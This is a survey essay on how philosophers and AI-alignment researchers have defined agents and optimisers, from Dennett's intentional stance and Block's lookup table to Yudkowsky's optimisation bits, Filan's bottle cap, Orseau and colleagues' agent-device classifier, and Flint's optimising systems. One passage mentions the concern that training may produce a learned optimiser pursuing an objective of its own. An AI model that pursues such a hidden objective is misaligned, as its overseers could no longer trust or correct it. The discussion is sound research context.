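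The design stance can't predict a breakdown, and the intentional stance can't predict a mistake caused by a flaw in the program. Dennett thought the choice between stances was practical. He dismissed doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs, because its opponent would make the same predictions whatever they called the things they attributed to it. His 1971 definition is therefore behavioural and depends on who is predicting.

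Dennett also addressed the difficulty of separating beliefs from desires. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. We credit it with beliefs appropriate to its surroundings and desires appropriate to its needs. Dennett acknowledged that these attributions are circular, since each depends on the other. He based them on natural selection, which gives an observer some reason to expect good design even in creatures on an unknown planet.

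This is an assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that an observer needs one of this kind. It is reasonable for a mouse, but it doesn't help with the well-trained rat that kept pressing a lever after its food had become repellent, because that rat may not be rational.

### A lectern, some Martians and 900 dots

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He excluded the lectern in a lecture hall because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. One could correctly predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would not move.

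That answer makes belief seem to depend on the observer's limitations. Robert Nozick had imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and who would no more need the intentional stance for people than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he phoned in an order for 500 shares and still miss a real pattern. To see it, they would have to recognize that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

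Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white dots, repeated along each row. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, it is much shorter to send the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each.

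By this test, a system's behaviour can show a real pattern of goal-seeking even if no part of the system stores the goal. The path of a marble in a bowl also has a short description.

### From the pattern to the mechanism

In *True Believers*, Dennett separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern in behaviour, which he considered beyond doubt. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces this behaviour, with a separate internal state for each belief. The second claim is close to the agent structure problem, and he thought it was an open empirical question.

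Dennett's best argument for it started from the observation that giving a machine ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words to recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite and fast, yet it keeps learning new things, so it must use some compact and extendable form of representation. Language was the only such system anyone knew. He thought this was a good reason to look for something like a language in the brain, but he noted that every model of this kind so far had run into the same growth in complexity. The argument makes a lookup table implausible, but not knowing what else the brain could use is weak support for any particular alternative.

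Dennett also argued that richer behaviour restricts what can be inside a system. A simple thermostat's mechanism could also control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If it were given an eye that can recognise shivering people, some geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do far fewer other jobs without internal changes. With enough such additions, it fits practically only one kind of environment, and its states respond when that environment changes. This supports the conclusion that a versatile system's states must distinguish many situations, much as Nayebi later proved for memory. It doesn't show that a separate part does the modelling, and Dennett did not claim this. For him, an internal state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour.

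In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition" that would exclude the simple thermostat. Under this condition, an explanation by goals is worthwhile if it groups together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and probably no single physiological mechanism accounts for just those actions. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. The condition excludes the marble too, but an observer must know something about the mechanism to apply it. It also includes the lookup table, because the entries that serve a particular goal need not have anything mechanical in common.

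### Dennett's answer to the lookup table

Anyone who treats Block's conversation machine, a lookup table, as a rational speaker will predict its replies well. Philosophers already had a counterexample to behavioural definitions of pain, an actor who pretends perfectly to be in pain. A perfect pretender did not seem to work as a counterexample for intelligence, since a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent. Block meant the lookup table to provide a counterexample to behavioural definitions of intelligence.

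Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, first questioned whether such cases matter. Magnets attract iron and have atoms aligned in a certain way. If physicists found something that attracted iron without this alignment, they would have more important worries than whether to call it a magnet, because their theory implies that the two properties go together. Dennett thought that behaviour and the internal organisation of minds go together in the same way. A table that came into being by accident is logically possible, but he was interested in the regularities of the actual world.

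This is a fair reply to an argument about definitions, but someone who wants to infer structure from behaviour needs to know which structure the behaviour indicates. Dennett wrote in the same essay that many internally different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Any structure those mechanisms share must therefore be fairly abstract.

Dennett's second answer was that a table can be the product of earlier intelligence. A ship's navigator can look up positions in a book because someone has already done the trigonometry. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to remarks nobody had made yet, the jokes would still have been his. So a lookup table that passed Turing's test would be evidence of an intelligent agent, though Dennett admitted that inspecting the machine might not reveal who the agent was. It might well be the programmers, whom Block had credited with the machine's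 puns. Garrabrant's clause about causal history, written 25 years later, relies on the same idea, and neither helps much in predicting what the machine will do next.

### Yudkowsky's bits and Filan's bottle cap

Like Dennett's chess player, Yudkowsky wanted to predict results without predicting every move. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he wrote that if he knows what a powerful intelligence prefers, he expects it to steer the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. To measure its power, rank all N possible outcomes and count the n that are at least as good as the one it reached. The power in bits is

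log₂(N / n).

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one reached, the result is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the result is 2 bits.

This definition is behavioural. Unlike Conant and Ashby's entropy, it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, but it does not supply the ranking. An observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can make any outcome the best of 1,024, and Shah used the same freedom to make twitching optimal. The number of bits also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. With one good outcome and one bad one, success counts as 1 bit, but dividing the bad outcome into 1,023 varieties raises this to 10.

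Even with a fixed ranking, the marble scores 10 bits if it stops in the lowest of 1,024 equal regions of the bowl. In a comment under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader considered the idea that a process as simple as water running downhill has no optimisation power. A program that is just as deterministic can now play checkers perfectly, so by that reasoning playing checkers would need no optimisation either. The reader suggested that a measure of how impressive a process is would have to be more complicated.

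A later rerun of the post summarises the idea slightly differently, in terms of how unlikely the goal would be without the process. This comparison helps exclude luck and outcomes that would have happened anyway, but it still counts other trivial systems as optimisers. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan pointed out that water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap than in one without, although the cap isn't trying to achieve anything. Likewise, Filan's bank balance is higher than it would be if he had no liver. The bottle cap is an even simpler counterexample than the marble because it doesn't move or correct anything.

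### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal and a tendency to choose the best actions for that goal. Let D be the average probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed actions, and A the corresponding probability for the agent hypotheses. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

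probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, which allow over 100 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest path, with occasional mistakes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

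| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

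For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent explanation of the fifth path depends on the assumption that agents sometimes change their goals. Without that assumption, its score is 92.1, and the device explanation scores better. For the random moves, the method gives a probability of 92 per cent to a device. But a four-sided die would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis, so the device is only the less bad of the two explanations compared.

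The method handles the marble quite well. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone, which one could describe as wanting to reach the ground. That description doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. They place the thermostat on the boundary because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

The method tests only whether a path is better described as an agent's or a device's. In the simulator, the experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a person may be steering it even when the method classifies it as a device. The comparison also favours agents, because the agent hypotheses are given the map and the planning without a penalty for complexity. If the devices include every computable rule, weighted by length, one of those rules is an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at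 most the fixed length of the interpreter to the description, however long the observations continue. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. As with the lookup table, the distinction between an agent and something that merely behaves like one then depends on a limit on resources.

### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues instead defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. They used Filan's bottle cap to explain why behaviour isn't enough. People searched for a good design for the cap, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A lookup table filled in by clever programmers is likewise a product of optimisation but not an optimiser. This definition ignores a device's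 history, to which Dennett and Garrabrant gave some weight.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how much the two 2018–2019 definitions differ. Orseau and colleagues note that its policy network, which proposes moves, plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through future positions. They think the network strongly invites the intentional stance, since "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. For Hubinger and colleagues, the network would be an optimiser only if it performed some search internally. Nagel's objection to Mayr, that people recognise goals without seeing any program, also applies to this definition, as does Okasha's reply.

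"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its internal structure because of the concern that training a machine-learning model could produce an optimiser with an objective of its own. One reason it gives for this concern is that training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a compact way to produce good actions in many situations. Altair's conjecture later expressed this argument as a limit on a policy's length.

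Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objected that the word "optimiser" covered two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, score each one and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets only one run, and each action changes the situation in which it must act next. Yudkowsky's measure can give both the same score, although they differ structurally in how they evaluate options. A chess program combines them, selecting among simulated moves to control a real game. The homeostat falls between the two, because it selects among settings but undergoes the effects of each one that fails.

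### Flint's optimising systems

In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Flint returned to defining optimisation by behaviour, but considered the whole system instead of one part of it. An optimising system tends to move into a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, even if something disturbs it. When a builder is at work, the system includes both the builder and the bricks. The bottle and its cap are not an optimising system, because water that someone tips out doesn't return.

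This is very close to plasticity and persistence, so the marble also qualifies. Flint accepted that result and looked for differences of degree, such as whether the part that does the optimising is separate from what it acts on, and whether a small change to the system would give it a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but changing the marble's target means reshaping the bowl. These questions are partly about structure, as Nagel's repair was. The basic definition also depends on success. Of the two feedback devices that differed only in how strongly they responded to error, only the one whose swings shrank would be an optimising system.

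Dovetail now uses "optimisation" for the general phenomenon, which includes a ball rolling into a valley, and treats an agent as a special kind of optimisation process. It calls part of a system an "optimiser" if one can attribute the optimisation to that part. Researchers can therefore measure the ball's optimisation in bits without calling the ball an agent, but these definitions don't specify what distinguishes agents from other optimisation processes.

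Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed starting with a selection pressure, such as evolution, training or competition for profit, and a broad class of environments, then deriving what kinds of parts the surviving systems must have and how those parts fit together. Such a theorem would draw a conclusion about structure from a premise about behaviour. Wentworth counted coherence theorems among the existing examples, although a year later he rejected such as-if results as an answer to the agent structure problem. The lookup table is a problem here too, because it can pass any test that measures only performance.

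### Who drew on whom

The documented links to control theory are mainly the good regulator theorem, which Garrabrant, Wentworth and Harwood all took up, and the internal model principle, which Harwood also studied. Wentworth included his repaired version of the good regulator theorem among the selection theorems.

Dennett's influence came separately. Orseau and colleagues cite him and use his thermostat example. They also cite Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, but none of the classic works of cybernetics or control theory. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarised his three stances for readers interested in AI alignment. Dennett himself had a link to the earlier period. *True Believers* recommends a 1979 discussion of thermostats by John McCarthy, who had edited *Automata Studies* (1956) with Shannon. Dennett therefore knew McCarthy's later work, but this does not show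 that he took the intentional stance from *Automata Studies*.

In other cases, the only evidence of influence is resemblance. Demski's guided missile resembles the torpedo example from 1943, and Flint's ball in a valley raises the same problem as Nagel's work, but these examples are common enough that people could choose them independently. Yudkowsky's use of bits resembles Conant and Ashby's, but anyone measuring how small a target is might use a logarithm.

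The two traditions meet in research on "as-if agency", which Simon McGregor began in the 2010s. McGregor organised the 2016 workshop whose discussions led to *Agents and Devices*. Virgo and colleagues build on his programme, which they describe as an attempt to formalise Dennett's intentional stance. They also draw explicitly on control theory, citing Ashby, Conant and Ashby, and Francis and Wonham. They credit Wentworth's 2021 post with pointing out a gap in the good regulator theorem, so agent foundations has in turn influenced academic work on regulation.

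Their theorem about the beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator continues Dennett's approach, and they treat goals the same way. The states that an observer counts as good for a robot may come from its designer's specification. For an organism, they may be a useful fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about its evolution, on which Dennett had also based desires. The good states may be internal to the system, so an animal that keeps its own temperature within a healthy range counts as having beliefs about its surroundings, even though its goal concerns only its temperature.

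As-if agency differs from Dennett's position on the lectern. Virgo and colleagues can count the lectern as a good regulator, like a doorstop, because their definition requires only that the attribution be consistent. The attribution need not predict anything new or describe anything inside the lectern.
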